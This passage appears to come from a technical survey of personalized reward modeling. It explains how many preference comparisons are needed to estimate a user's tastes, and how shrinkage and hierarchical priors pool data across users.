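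A value of τ measured on one pair of answers describes only that pair, even if it is correct. A personal reward model needs tastes that carry over to new prompts, so a developer should also compare each user's choices on two different prompts, both offering a detailed and a concise answer. The covariance between the two choices, which measures how much they vary together across users, then replaces τ. In the running example it equals τ, because a user's weight is the same for every prompt. If real users' choices had a much lower covariance on different prompts than on exact repeats, their stable opinions would mostly concern the particular answers and would be of little use for predicting their choices on new prompts.

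An option to abstain separates inconsistent users from indifferent ones, which repeated questions cannot do because both groups contradict themselves half the time. The share of users who abstain directly measures how many have no preference to report, though it does not show whether they find the answers equally good, equally bad or impossible to compare. Abstentions alone cannot separate the camps from the inconsistent users, because neither would abstain. In simulations with all three kinds of question, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule for deciding how to respond did little better than guessing when it used only single choices. Adding either repeats or abstentions resolved part of the confusion, and adding both resolved all of it.

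Developers can repeat a small subset of questions and collect single answers for the rest, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest, but the subset can't be tiny. In the example with τ at 0.16, 75 repeated choices would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.11, even if the developer knew the disagreement between users exactly, so the result would be compatible with no stable differences. About 140 repeats would put the estimate two standard errors above zero, and about 1,400 would measure τ to within 0.05. Too few single answers also bias the estimate of τ downward, because the usual calculation squares the estimated average choice, and that square is too large on average. With 20 single answers in this example, the bias is 0.04, a quarter of the true value.

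### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of preferences over AI responses. The study measured whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's stored memories of them. Each participant supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each, one written with access to those memories and one without. They could prefer either answer slightly or strongly, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

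| First choice | Same response preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants thus failed to repeat their choice in 32% of cases, which is the figure used in the worked example above. The 40% in that example is invented, and this study cannot supply a real value for it. Every participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people saw the same pair. The data therefore cannot show how often participants would have disagreed with each other, or whether those disagreements would have persisted.

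It does suggest how well any reward model could predict such choices. The limit is the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach given that people do not always repeat themselves. The best possible predictor names the response that the user picks more often. If the user picks it with probability x, the prediction is correct with probability x, and two separate answers agree with probability

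x² + (1 − x)²

If x is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 68% requires x to be 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the ceiling is 80%. If people are instead certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, their answers agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which also makes 68%. A perfect predictor would be right on all of the first group and half of the second too, so the ceiling is only 68%. Any other mixture of firm and weak preferences with the same agreement rate has a ceiling between these two. In the running example, users agree with themselves 57.5% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 58% and 69%, and the true ceiling is 66%.

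The range of 68% to 80% is uncertain because it rests on 75 choices. If all 75 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 57% to 78%, and the ceiling could lie between 57% and 87%. The true uncertainty is greater because the choices come from only ten people, and one unusually careless participant could shift the result. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but it is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance.

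Two features of the design affect the ceiling in opposite directions. All 75 pairs had a clear winner the first time, although 18% of the judgements in the main dataset were ties. Including pairs that people found hard to separate would probably lower the agreement rate. But a switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" appears to count as a change. If 8 of the 24 changes were switches like this and a forced choice would have split them evenly, the agreement rate would be 73% and the ceiling would lie between 73% and 84%.

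A model's accuracy should be compared with the ceiling rather than with 100%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% for its own reward model, tested only on strong preferences. The retest implies a ceiling of roughly 74% to 85% for strong preferences, so the model may have more than ten points left to gain or almost none.

### What one choice per user hides about the average

One choice per user is not enough even to estimate the average reward across users, however many users are surveyed. This is because the Bradley-Terry formula is curved. A very strong preference moves the average reward a lot but barely changes the user's choices, since the probability of choosing an answer cannot exceed 100%.

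Two hypothetical populations choose between a detailed and a concise answer. In the first, every user has a weight of 0.21 on detail. In the second, three quarters of users have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of −4.

| | Uniform population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for the detailed answer | 55% | 55% |
| Average weight on detail | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| Same user gives two different answers | 49% | 30% |

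If each user answers once, the two populations look the same, but the average user likes detail in the uniform population and dislikes it in the divided one. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, whichever continuous model describes how rewards lead to choices. Aiyer and Shao credit Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) with a similar result when each user makes one comparison. The problem also affects personal models, because developers often use the population average as a first guess about a new user.

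Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the error leads a system to choose a summary that no user strongly prefers. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so a system trained on pooled choices ranks them first.

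Two choices from each person make a partial correction possible. Shirali and colleagues' method first estimates how often the same person picks the same response twice. It then subtracts the square of the overall rate, leaving the variance of p, which underlies persistent disagreement. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve gives an approximate variance of rewards, which the method uses to correct the average. In the running example, the estimated standard deviation of users' weights is 0.68, compared with a true value of 0.75. The approximation is less accurate when preferences are stronger, because the curve bends more over the range that users occupy.

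More answers per user allow a better correction, and Aiyer and Shao work out how many are necessary. They rely on the fact that the log-odds, and hence the difference in reward, equal an infinite sum:

[p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

Each term corresponds to repeated choices. For instance, p³ is the probability that the user picks the detailed answer three times in a row. Observing k answers from each user is therefore enough to estimate the first k terms, averaged over users. For a user with a weight of 1, the first five terms add up to 0.93. For a weight of −4, they add up to only −2.2, so estimating strong preferences takes more answers per user. Aiyer and Shao assume a known limit on how large reward differences can be, which guarantees that the missing terms shrink quickly.

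Under that assumption, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average reward that the ranking must resolve. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Most users can answer fewer times than this, because one of their methods draws the number of answers at random for each user, usually one or two. It gives extra weight to the rare longer runs to make up for the terms missing from the shorter ones. In simulations with five language models, this method used between 1 and 2.24 answers per user on average, even as the smallest gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002.

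The method still needs many users. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires four times as many users. The result also concerns only the average, and two answers from one person remain weak evidence about that person. The average also doesn't separate strong tastes from consistent choices, so the quarter of users with a weight of −4 may count for more only because they choose more consistently.

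### Rankings of three responses

Asking someone the same question twice is awkward, so a developer might prefer to ask for more in a single sitting. Saravanan and colleagues cite Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) as showing that choices between two responses do not generally identify hidden differences between users without some richer form of question. One option is to ask each user to rank three responses, which gives three linked choices by the same person.

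Suppose half of users rank a short, a medium and a long answer in that order, and the other half rank them in reverse. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. The same would happen if all six orders were equally common, so separate pairwise comparisons from different people cannot distinguish the two populations. Having each user rank all three answers would easily show the difference, because the divided population produces only two of the six orders.

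Rankings can separate stable types of user from noise only if the noise has a known form, such as independent errors in how much a user likes each response. Errors of that kind would sometimes put a medium-length answer first or last. But suppose every user preferred shorter answers on busy days and longer ones on quiet days. The medium answer would then always rank in the middle, and a single ranking from each user would look the same as if some users always preferred short answers and others always preferred long ones.

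Researchers can already get rankings from PRISM by sorting a participant's ratings of the first responses in a conversation. These rankings are evidence about which preferences go together within a person at one moment. To find out whether those preferences last, researchers would still have to ask the same people again on another day.

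## Working out how many comparisons a user must give

After establishing that users differ in how much they value detail, a developer may want to measure the weight one user gives it. If the developer has only that user's answers, the number needed depends on how much information each answer provides about the weight. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this amount.

### The information in one comparison

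Let x be the difference in detail between two answers, so that the difference in reward is wx, and let p be the chance that the user picks the detailed one. Write y = 1 if the user does so and y = 0 otherwise. To judge how well a candidate weight fits this choice, take the logarithm of the probability that the weight gives to it. As the weight increases, this measure of fit changes at the rate (y − p)x. At the true weight the rate averages zero, and its variance is

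information in one answer = p(1 − p)x²

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. Information from separate answers adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 1 divided by the total. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, n comparisons with a one-unit difference provide at most n/4. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is therefore at least 2/√n.

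| Answers | Who gives about this many | Smallest standard error | Margin of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A typical Arena visitor | 1.15 | ±2.3 |
| 10 | | 0.63 | ±1.2 |
| 22 | The median PRISM participant | 0.43 | ±0.8 |
| 67 | The median Community Alignment annotator | 0.24 | ±0.5 |
| 125 | | 0.18 | ±0.35 |

*The table assumes that every comparison is independent and differs by one unit of detail, which is generous to all three datasets.*

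An error of 0.63 after ten answers is nearly as large as the spread of 0.75 between users in the running example. A 95% interval based on that error and centred on the population mean would include about 90% of all users. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers, as with cycles in an n-of-1 trial.

With few comparisons, the usual estimate of a weight can also be infinite. A user with a weight of 2 has a 28% chance of picking the detailed answer in all ten comparisons, and every increase in the estimated weight then makes that record more probable. Software avoids this by penalising large weights, but the size of the estimate then depends on the penalty.

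### Measuring a preference and acting on it

Suppose a developer wants to show that a user with a weight of 0.5 has any preference. The usual test, at the 5% level, requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true weight must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.80 from zero. The standard error after n answers is 2/√n, so setting 0.5 equal to 2.80 × 2/√n gives n = (5.6/0.5)², or about 125 answers. A user with a weight of 0.25 would have to give about 500.

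Choosing which kind of answer to show takes fewer comparisons. If the developer follows the majority of the user's choices, 43 comparisons are enough to pick the kind the user prefers 95% of the time when the weight is 0.5, and 11 are enough when it is −1. Users with weaker preferences must give more comparisons, but they also lose less when the developer chooses wrong.

### Several features at once

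With d features, the information becomes a matrix that covers every combination of weights. In the best case, all the features vary independently by about one unit in every question and the choices stay close to even. Each weight then has an error variance of about 4/n, and the total squared error is

4d/n

With five features, it takes 50 answers to reduce the total squared error to 0.4, compared with ten answers for one feature. If each question varies only one feature, n answers spread evenly over d features provide only n/d answers for estimating each weight. The total squared error then rises to 4d²/n, so reaching 0.4 with five features takes 250 answers. With fewer answers than features, at least one combination of the weights cannot be identified.

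Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. In their setting, each of d responses has its own score, with no shared features. The average squared error in the reward difference, taken over the pairs actually compared, falls as d/n. The total squared error in the scores falls as d²/n at best, because each question involves only two of the d responses.

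The choice of pairs can make this worse. Comparing every response with one common reference answer achieves the d²/n rate, as does comparing all possible pairs. If the user compares each response only with its neighbours in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain and the total error can grow at least as fast as d³/n. Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 140 workers per task judged the areas of circles, people's ages or the distances between cities. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest. Shah and colleagues also conjectured a formula for how any set of pairs affects the error, and *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, confirms one direction of it.

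These results hold only if the developer fixes the questions in advance and knows how noisy the answers are. The compared pairs must also link every response to every other, directly or through other responses, and the scores must stay within a known limit. Without that limit, the worst-case error is infinite, for the same reason that ten identical answers produce an infinite estimate.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cover the case of a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. When the questions cover every combination of features, their guarantee for the average squared error over the compared pairs is proportional to

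(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The quantity γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward difference of LB, where L limits the size of the features and B the size of the weights. If LB is 5 instead of nearly 0, the guarantee requires about 1,400 times as many comparisons. Real users will rarely be that unfavourable, but the factor shows how little the theorem promises when preferences may be very strong. It also contains an unspecified constant, so it shows how the error scales but cannot tell a developer what ten answers are worth.

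A small average error in the estimated rewards does not guarantee a good choice either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the user makes. This happens because responses that rarely appear in the data can have high estimated rewards by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing solves the problem in their example.

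All of this assumes the developer already knows which features matter. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also trained a neural reward model on one simulated user's answers alone. The model took more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

### Telling apart a known set of user types

A user could need to give fewer comparisons if the developer already knew that every user belonged to one of a few types. Suppose there are 20 equally common types, and the developer wants to identify a user's type with at most a 10% chance of error. Each type has a correct answer to each question, and users give the correct answer for their type 80% of the time.

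Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For an event with probability x, the uncertainty is

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Identifying one of 20 types with certainty takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. A 10% error rate permits some remaining uncertainty, and a result called Fano's inequality limits it to h(0.1) + 0.1 × log₂ 19 = 0.47 + 0.42 = 0.89 bits. The answers must therefore supply 4.32 − 0.89 = 3.43 bits. An answer that is right 80% of the time supplies at most 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 bits, so the number of answers must satisfy

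n ≥ 3.43 / 0.28 = 12.3

The user must give at least 13 answers, regardless of the questions or the method of analysis. More may be needed, because the calculation assumes that every question divides the remaining types as evenly as possible.

The number of answers needed depends more on how reliably the user answers than on the number of types. A user who answers correctly 95% of the time, like the simulated users of Ellis and colleagues, must give at least 5 answers. At 62%, the rate for a user at the population mean in the running example, each answer supplies only 0.044 bits and the minimum rises to 79. Doubling the number of types from 20 to 40 adds only about one bit, or about four more answers at 80% reliability.

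Shah and colleagues use the same inequality in their proof. They construct a large collection of possible score vectors, far enough apart to count as different but close enough to produce similar answers. The number of vectors grows exponentially with d, so the number of bits needed to tell them apart grows in proportion to d. The d/n arises because the bits needed grow this way and each answer supplies only a fraction of a bit.

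### Asking better questions

According to the formula p(1 − p)x², the developer can get more information from each question by increasing the difference between the answers, or by keeping the difference the same and making the choice closer to even. The table applies the first approach to a user with a weight of 0.5.

| Difference in detail | Chance of choosing the detailed answer | Information about the weight | Answers needed to show a preference |
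|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 62% | 0.24 | about 125 |
| 2 units | 73% | 0.79 | about 34 |
| 5 units | 92% | 1.75 | 9 |
| 10 units | 99% | 0.66 | 6 |

*The last column is for a test at the 5% level that succeeds at least 80% of the time.*

A five-unit difference cuts the number of answers needed from about 125 to 9. With larger differences, the user's choice becomes so predictable that it reveals less about the size of the weight, although it still shows the direction clearly. A difference is most informative when the user picks the preferred answer about 92% of the time.

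The saving depends on the reward rising steadily with detail. One unit is about 100 characters, and a user who likes an extra 100 may not like an extra 500. The wide comparison would then measure whether the user prefers very long answers rather than slightly longer ones.

For users with strong preferences, the developer can instead balance detail against another feature they like. With a weight of 2, a one-unit difference in detail supplies 0.10 units of information. If the concise answer has enough of the other feature to make the user equally likely to choose either answer, the same difference supplies 0.25. But to set up such a comparison, the developer must already know roughly how much the user values both features.

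### Planning the questions in advance

*Optimal experimental design* is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative measurements. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) applies it to image generation. Its algorithm, ED-PBRL, builds four image prompts phrase by phrase. After each phrase, the user picks the best of the four resulting images.

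The algorithm describes each prompt by 768 numbers and treats the user's taste as a weighted sum of them. It then looks for four random rules for writing prompts that together would yield the most information. The amount of information depends on how likely the user is to pick each image, which depends on the unknown weights, so ED-PBRL assumes that the user is equally likely to pick any of the four images. There are too many possible sets of prompts to search one by one, so the algorithm optimises how often each rule uses each phrase. This problem has a single peak, which a standard method can find. The algorithm then draws prompts from the four rules, collects the user's choices and fits the weights with a penalty on large values.

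In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for users with ten different tastes, such as "watercolor" or "noir". After 300 choices, the fitted weights predicted 60.4% of held-out choices with designed questions and 51.1% with random prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. The designed questions did better for seven tastes and worse for three, with differences from +28 to −23 percentage points. If the ten tastes are a sample of possible users, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about −3 to +21 points. Schacht and colleagues also tested each method on questions held out from its own set, so the gain may partly reflect designed questions being easier to predict.

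Even 300 choices are fewer than half the 768 weights, so the penalty determines most of their values. The test supports using planned questions when a few hundred answers are available, but it provides no evidence about using them with only ten. A preliminary study with one human participant produced only example images.

### Adapting the questions to the answers

PReF, a system by Shenfeld and colleagues, chooses questions one at a time. It describes a user by six to eight weights on reward functions learned from other people, which keeps d small. After each answer, it re-estimates the weights and adds up the information from all the answers, using the same p(1 − p) formula. It then finds the combination of weights it has the least information about and generates two responses that differ along that combination.

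With simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 selected questions and compared personalised responses with ordinary ones from GPT-4o. The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The volunteer study had no group that answered random questions, so it doesn't show how much selecting the questions helped. The personalised responses were also revisions of the ordinary ones, so some may have won because they were second drafts.

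Adaptive questions help most when the user answers reliably. Suppose a developer wants to know how much extra formality would make up for one unit less detail. If the user is perfectly consistent, the developer can use bisection, where each answer halves the remaining range and ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. If the answers are noisy, none of them rules out any value for certain, and the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, however well the developer chooses the questions.

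There is also less to gain from adapting questions to earlier answers. For a user with a weight of 0.5, a one-unit question supplies 94% of the maximum information possible at that difference, so a perfectly balanced one would add only 6%. Early estimates are imprecise too, with a standard error of at least 1.15 after three answers, so questions tailored to them may suit a different user.

Much of the benefit of selecting questions therefore comes from covering every feature, which doesn't require any answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference the earlier questions covered least. This rule depends only on the earlier questions, so a developer could prepare the whole list beforehand. Schacht and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that updates after each batch of answers, but they did not test it against the fixed version.

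### Asking for more than a choice

A user who ranks several responses provides more information than one who compares two. When the responses differ at random and the user's preferences are weak, ranking three responses provides as much information as 2.3 separate comparisons, and ranking four provides as much as 3.8. A ranking of four contains six pairs, so counting each pair as a separate answer would overstate the evidence by more than half. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it into pairs.

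Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* that a full ranking is harder to recover when users pick only their favourite from each list, because the data contain little information about responses that rarely win. This may not matter for a chatbot that needs only the best response.

Rating the strength of each preference may reveal much more than a choice does, since a number can hold more detail. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) prove in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that directly observing the scores of eight candidates can take about 24 times fewer samples than binary comparisons. Their theorem assumes the scores are exact, and their experiments use scores from an AI judge.

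A person's ratings contain the same fluctuations that make their choices inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect report of how strongly the user prefers one response at that moment would supply 1/3 of a unit of information, compared with about 1/4 for a near-even choice. With such reports, the earlier calculation would require 94 answers instead of 125. Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that errors from ratings and comparisons have "identical scalings apart from constant pre-factors".

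In practice, ratings can even be worse than comparisons. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk in which some workers compared items and others scored them. Comparisons derived from the scores had more errors or disagreements than direct comparisons in six of the seven tasks. Scoring also took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. Scores did slightly better in the remaining task, rating advertising taglines, which is perhaps the closest of the seven to judging text from a chatbot.

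Recording response times requires no extra effort from the user. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) models a choice as a build-up of evidence. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the difference in reward, while random noise pushes it either way, and the user answers when it reaches one of two limits. Strong preferences therefore produce faster and more consistent choices. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

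In the same model, a choice together with its response time supplies sinh(Δ)/Δ times as much information as the choice alone, if the developer knows the limits and how long the user spends reading. Here Δ is the difference in reward and sinh(Δ) is (e^Δ − e^−Δ)/2. The gain is 4% for a difference of 0.5, 18% for a difference of 1 and 81% for a difference of 2. Timing therefore helps least with weak preferences, which take the most answers to measure.

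*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tested the approach on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Response times preserved information that choices alone lose, but the test estimated the group's average preference. The options were also just amounts and dates, which take little time to read.

Results for AI responses are less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose method did well with simulated response times, also tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Real response times did not help, possibly because they included the time workers spent justifying their choices. The workers also stated whether each preference was slight or clear. Using these statements improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Agreement between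 four workers was a better measure of preference strength and reduced the number of comparisons needed by about 30%, but it cannot be obtained from a single user.

A written reason could provide as much information as many choices. If it rules out half of the possible user types, it supplies one bit, as much as about four answers at 80% reliability or 23 at 62%. It can also separate features that always vary together, such as detail and length, which no number of similar comparisons can do. But people may describe their tastes inaccurately or leave out what matters most.

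Shenfeld and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, using instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons. However, language models playing the participants both answered the comparisons and judged the responses, which probably made the comparisons more reliable than real ones. The experiment also did not test written instructions and comparisons together.

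### When the user's taste changes

So far the user's weight has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that it varies from task to task with a standard deviation of s, because the user wants more detail in medical answers than in recipes, for example. If the user gives n answers spread evenly over m tasks, the variance of the estimated average weight is about

4/n + s²/m

The second term doesn't shrink when the user answers more questions about the same tasks. If s = 0.5, for illustration, 125 answers about a single task estimate the user's average weight no better than 14 answers from someone whose taste doesn't vary between tasks. Spreading the 125 answers over ten tasks makes them equivalent to about 70 such answers. If a developer instead wants a separate weight for each task, five tasks take five times as many answers as one.

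Gradual change also limits the value of a long history. If a user's weight drifts at random by about 0.1 between answers, it typically moves by 0.5 over 25 answers. Even if the developer discounts old answers in the best possible way, the standard error never falls below about 0.44, however long the record is. Roughly 20 answers from a stable user would give the same accuracy.

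## Combining one user's answers with data from other users

A developer usually has answers from many other users, and these are also evidence about the user in question. In the running example, users' weights on detail have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so a weight of 4 is almost impossible, even if it best fits a few noisy choices. Statisticians call this distribution of weights across users the population prior. Combining it with the user's own answers gives a more accurate estimate on average, and it helps most when the user has answered few questions.

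### How far to move an estimate towards the average

Suppose a user's answers alone give an unbiased estimate of their weight. Pooling, also known as shrinkage, moves this estimate towards the population mean:

pooled estimate = B × own estimate + (1 − B) × population mean

The number B lies between 0 and 1. To find its best value, write u for the difference between the user's true weight and the population mean, and e for the random error in the user's own estimate. The error in the pooled estimate is then Be − (1 − B)u. Across users, u and e both average zero and are unrelated, so the mean squared error is

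B² × sampling variance + (1 − B)² × between-user variance

The sampling variance is the variance of e, and the between-user variance is the variance of u. A larger B lets in more random error, while a smaller B discards more of what makes the user different. The total is smallest when

B = between-user variance / (between-user variance + sampling variance)

and it then equals B times the sampling variance. In the running example, the between-user variance is 0.75², or 0.5625, and the sampling variance after n answers is about 4/n.

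| Answers | B | Mean squared error, own answers only | Mean squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Using the population mean as the estimate for every user gives an error of 0.56. An estimate based only on the user's own answers is worse than that after five answers and becomes better only after eight. The pooled estimate, which combines the user's answers with the population prior, is more accurate than both throughout, because the prior adds as much information as about seven extra answers (4/0.5625). With ten answers, the pooled estimate is about as accurate as an estimate from 17 answers alone.

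If a user picks the detailed answer in three of ten comparisons, the estimate from that user's answers alone is log(3/7), or −0.85, and the pooled estimate is about −0.29. Both favour concise answers, but the first gives a 30% chance that the user will choose the detailed answer next time, and the second gives 43%. For a user who picks the detailed answer in two of five comparisons, the pooled estimate is slightly positive, so the chatbot should keep giving that user detailed answers for now, even though the user chose the concise answer three times.

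The formula needs a finite estimate, and none exists for a user who picks the detailed answer ten times out of ten. The exact method multiplies the prior probability of each possible weight by the probability of the user's answers under that weight, then rescales the results to give the posterior distribution. For this user, the most probable weight is about 1.5. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of such a posterior as the user's weights. The exact method also shows that the table slightly understates the error. The average answer in the example supplies 0.21 units of information rather than the maximum of 0.25, so the error after ten answers is at least 0.26.

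### Estimating the prior from the users themselves

In practice, the developer has to estimate the prior's mean and variance from users' answers, an approach called empirical Bayes. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies it to PRISM participants' ratings, which run from 0 to 100. A shared reward model first scores every response. Because people use the rating scale differently, Raj then fits a separate straight line for each participant to convert the model's scores into that participant's ratings.

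The slopes of these lines vary between participants, partly by chance. As in a series of n-of-1 trials, Raj subtracts the variance due to chance to estimate the between-user variance. The population mean is an average of the slopes that gives more weight to the precise ones. Raj then calculates a separate B for each participant, which is smaller if their ratings are few or erratic. The smaller the B, the further Raj moves that participant's slope towards the mean. The heights of the lines are adjusted in the same way.

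The subtraction can produce a negative number, which Raj replaces with zero. This would happen in Senn's simulated asthma trial, where chance alone could explain the spread between patients. B is then zero, so every patient's estimate is the overall average, even for the patient who seemed to benefit most.

The developer needs many users to estimate B reliably. In the running example with ten answers each, the variance of users' own estimates is about 0.96, of which 0.40 is sampling variance and the remaining 0.56 is B. With 1,000 users, the developer could estimate B with a standard error of about 0.04. With 20 users, the standard error would be about 0.3, so the data would be compatible with a B of 0.4 or 0.7.

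Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 participants. The typical error was 25.5 points when everybody shared one line, 23.7 when each participant had a separate line and 23.3 with pooling. Most of the improvement came from giving each participant a separate line. These lines correct for how people use the scale, not for what they like. A line that slopes upwards leaves the participant's ranking of responses unchanged.

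Pooled lines predicted better than separate ones for 77% of participants. Pooling did not help everyone because B is chosen to minimise the average error across users, which introduces a bias of (1 − B)u into each user's estimate. For a user far from the mean, that bias can outweigh the reduction in random error. A theorem by Willard James and Charles Stein has the same limitation. When a statistician estimates three or more quantities with equal, normally distributed errors, a suitable amount of shrinkage lowers the total expected squared error, whatever the true values are, but is not guaranteed to lower the expected error for any single quantity.

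A developer could also move each user's estimate towards the mean of similar people rather than the mean of everybody. This helps only if the recorded characteristics predict what the developer wants to estimate. Raj checked six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, against participants' lines. After correcting for multiple tests, Raj found a relationship only with gender, which explained 1.8% of the variance in the lines' heights. Demographics might predict tastes better than they predict rating habits, but this test provides no evidence about that.

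### Hierarchical models in medicine and marketing

Medical statisticians use the same approach to combine n-of-1 trials. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (Schmid and Yang, 2022) describes a two-level hierarchical model. The lower level relates a patient's measurements to the treatments the patient took, and the upper level assumes that the treatment effects of different patients follow a common normal distribution. If the measurements are also normal and the variances are known, the pooling formula gives each patient's estimate.

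Unlike empirical Bayes, their Bayesian version also treats the population mean and variance as uncertain, so each patient's estimate includes uncertainty about how much to pool. This matters most in a small series of trials, because the between-patient variance is hard to estimate from few patients, and the result can depend on what the analyst assumed about that variance beforehand.

Pooling also requires that the analyst has no prior reason to expect a larger effect in one person than in another. Schmid and Yang's main example shows how this assumption can fail. The PRODUCE study assigned 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease to alternate between two special diets in eight-week periods. Twenty-one completed all four periods, nine finished early after trying both diets, and 24 withdrew before that. Schmid and Yang counted a child as a responder to the stricter diet if it probably reduced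 the child's pain by a meaningful amount and was unlikely to have made it worse. The responders were 12 of the 21 children who completed the study, five of the nine who finished early, and only four of the 24 who withdrew.

Schmid and Yang fitted a separate model to each group, so the estimates for children who withdrew did not move towards the average of those who stayed. Part of the difference may be due to missing data, since a child with few measurements is less likely to meet the rule. A chatbot developer faces a similar problem when the prior comes from paid annotators or unusually active users, whose tastes may differ from those of people who give feedback two or three times and then stop.

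Marketing researchers have long had data on many shoppers, with only a few choices from each. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996) used a hierarchical model to estimate individual households' tastes from their purchases, in order to decide which households should get which coupons. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* has a chapter on making such individual estimates with the mixed logit models mentioned earlier. In a simulation in that chapter, the estimates get closer to people's true weights as the number of choices per person increases.

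In the running example, the pooled estimates are also less spread out than users' true weights. Their variance is a fraction B of the variance of the true weights, where B is about 12% after one answer, 58% after ten and 88% after 50. After ten answers, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the true weights, and about 19% of users have a negative estimate, although 25% have a negative weight. A developer who wants to know how many users prefer concise answers should therefore use the fitted prior instead of counting pooled estimates.

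### What each method assumes about how users differ

Language models involve many more features than the running example, and those features are unknown. Methods for personal reward models therefore use other users' data to learn what people's tastes have in common and where a new user is likely to fall. Each method in effect uses a different prior, although most of the papers don't describe it that way.

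| Method | Learned from other users | Learned for a new user | Assumption about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | A few reward functions | Weights of zero or more that add up to one | Everybody's taste is a blend of the shared functions |
| PReF | A few reward functions | Weights of either sign, with a penalty on large ones | Tastes combine the shared functions, and extreme weights are rare |
| Reward features | A list of features | Weights of either sign | People judge by the same features but value them differently |
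| PAL | A few typical users and a measure of similarity | The proportions in which to mix the typical users | Nobody lies outside the range of the typical users |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reward functions and starting weights | A small adjustment to the starting weights | A short adjustment can reach everybody's taste |
| FSPO | The parameters of a language model | Nothing; the model reads the user's choices | Real users resemble the simulated users in the training data |

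*LoRe* starts from an existing reward model that represents each response by 4,096 numbers. A few choices cannot determine 4,096 weights for one user, so LoRe condenses these numbers into a few reward functions shared by all users. It fits the functions and each training user's weights on them together, maximizing the probability of the observed choices. Every training user counts equally, however many comparisons they gave. For each new user, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and fits only the user's few weights.

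LoRe reduces the number of weights to estimate by restricting a new user to blends of the shared reward functions, but it does not pull those weights towards the population mean. After a single choice, the best-fitting blend therefore puts all its weight on whichever function scores the chosen response furthest above the rejected one. Adding a prior over the weights would prevent such jumps.

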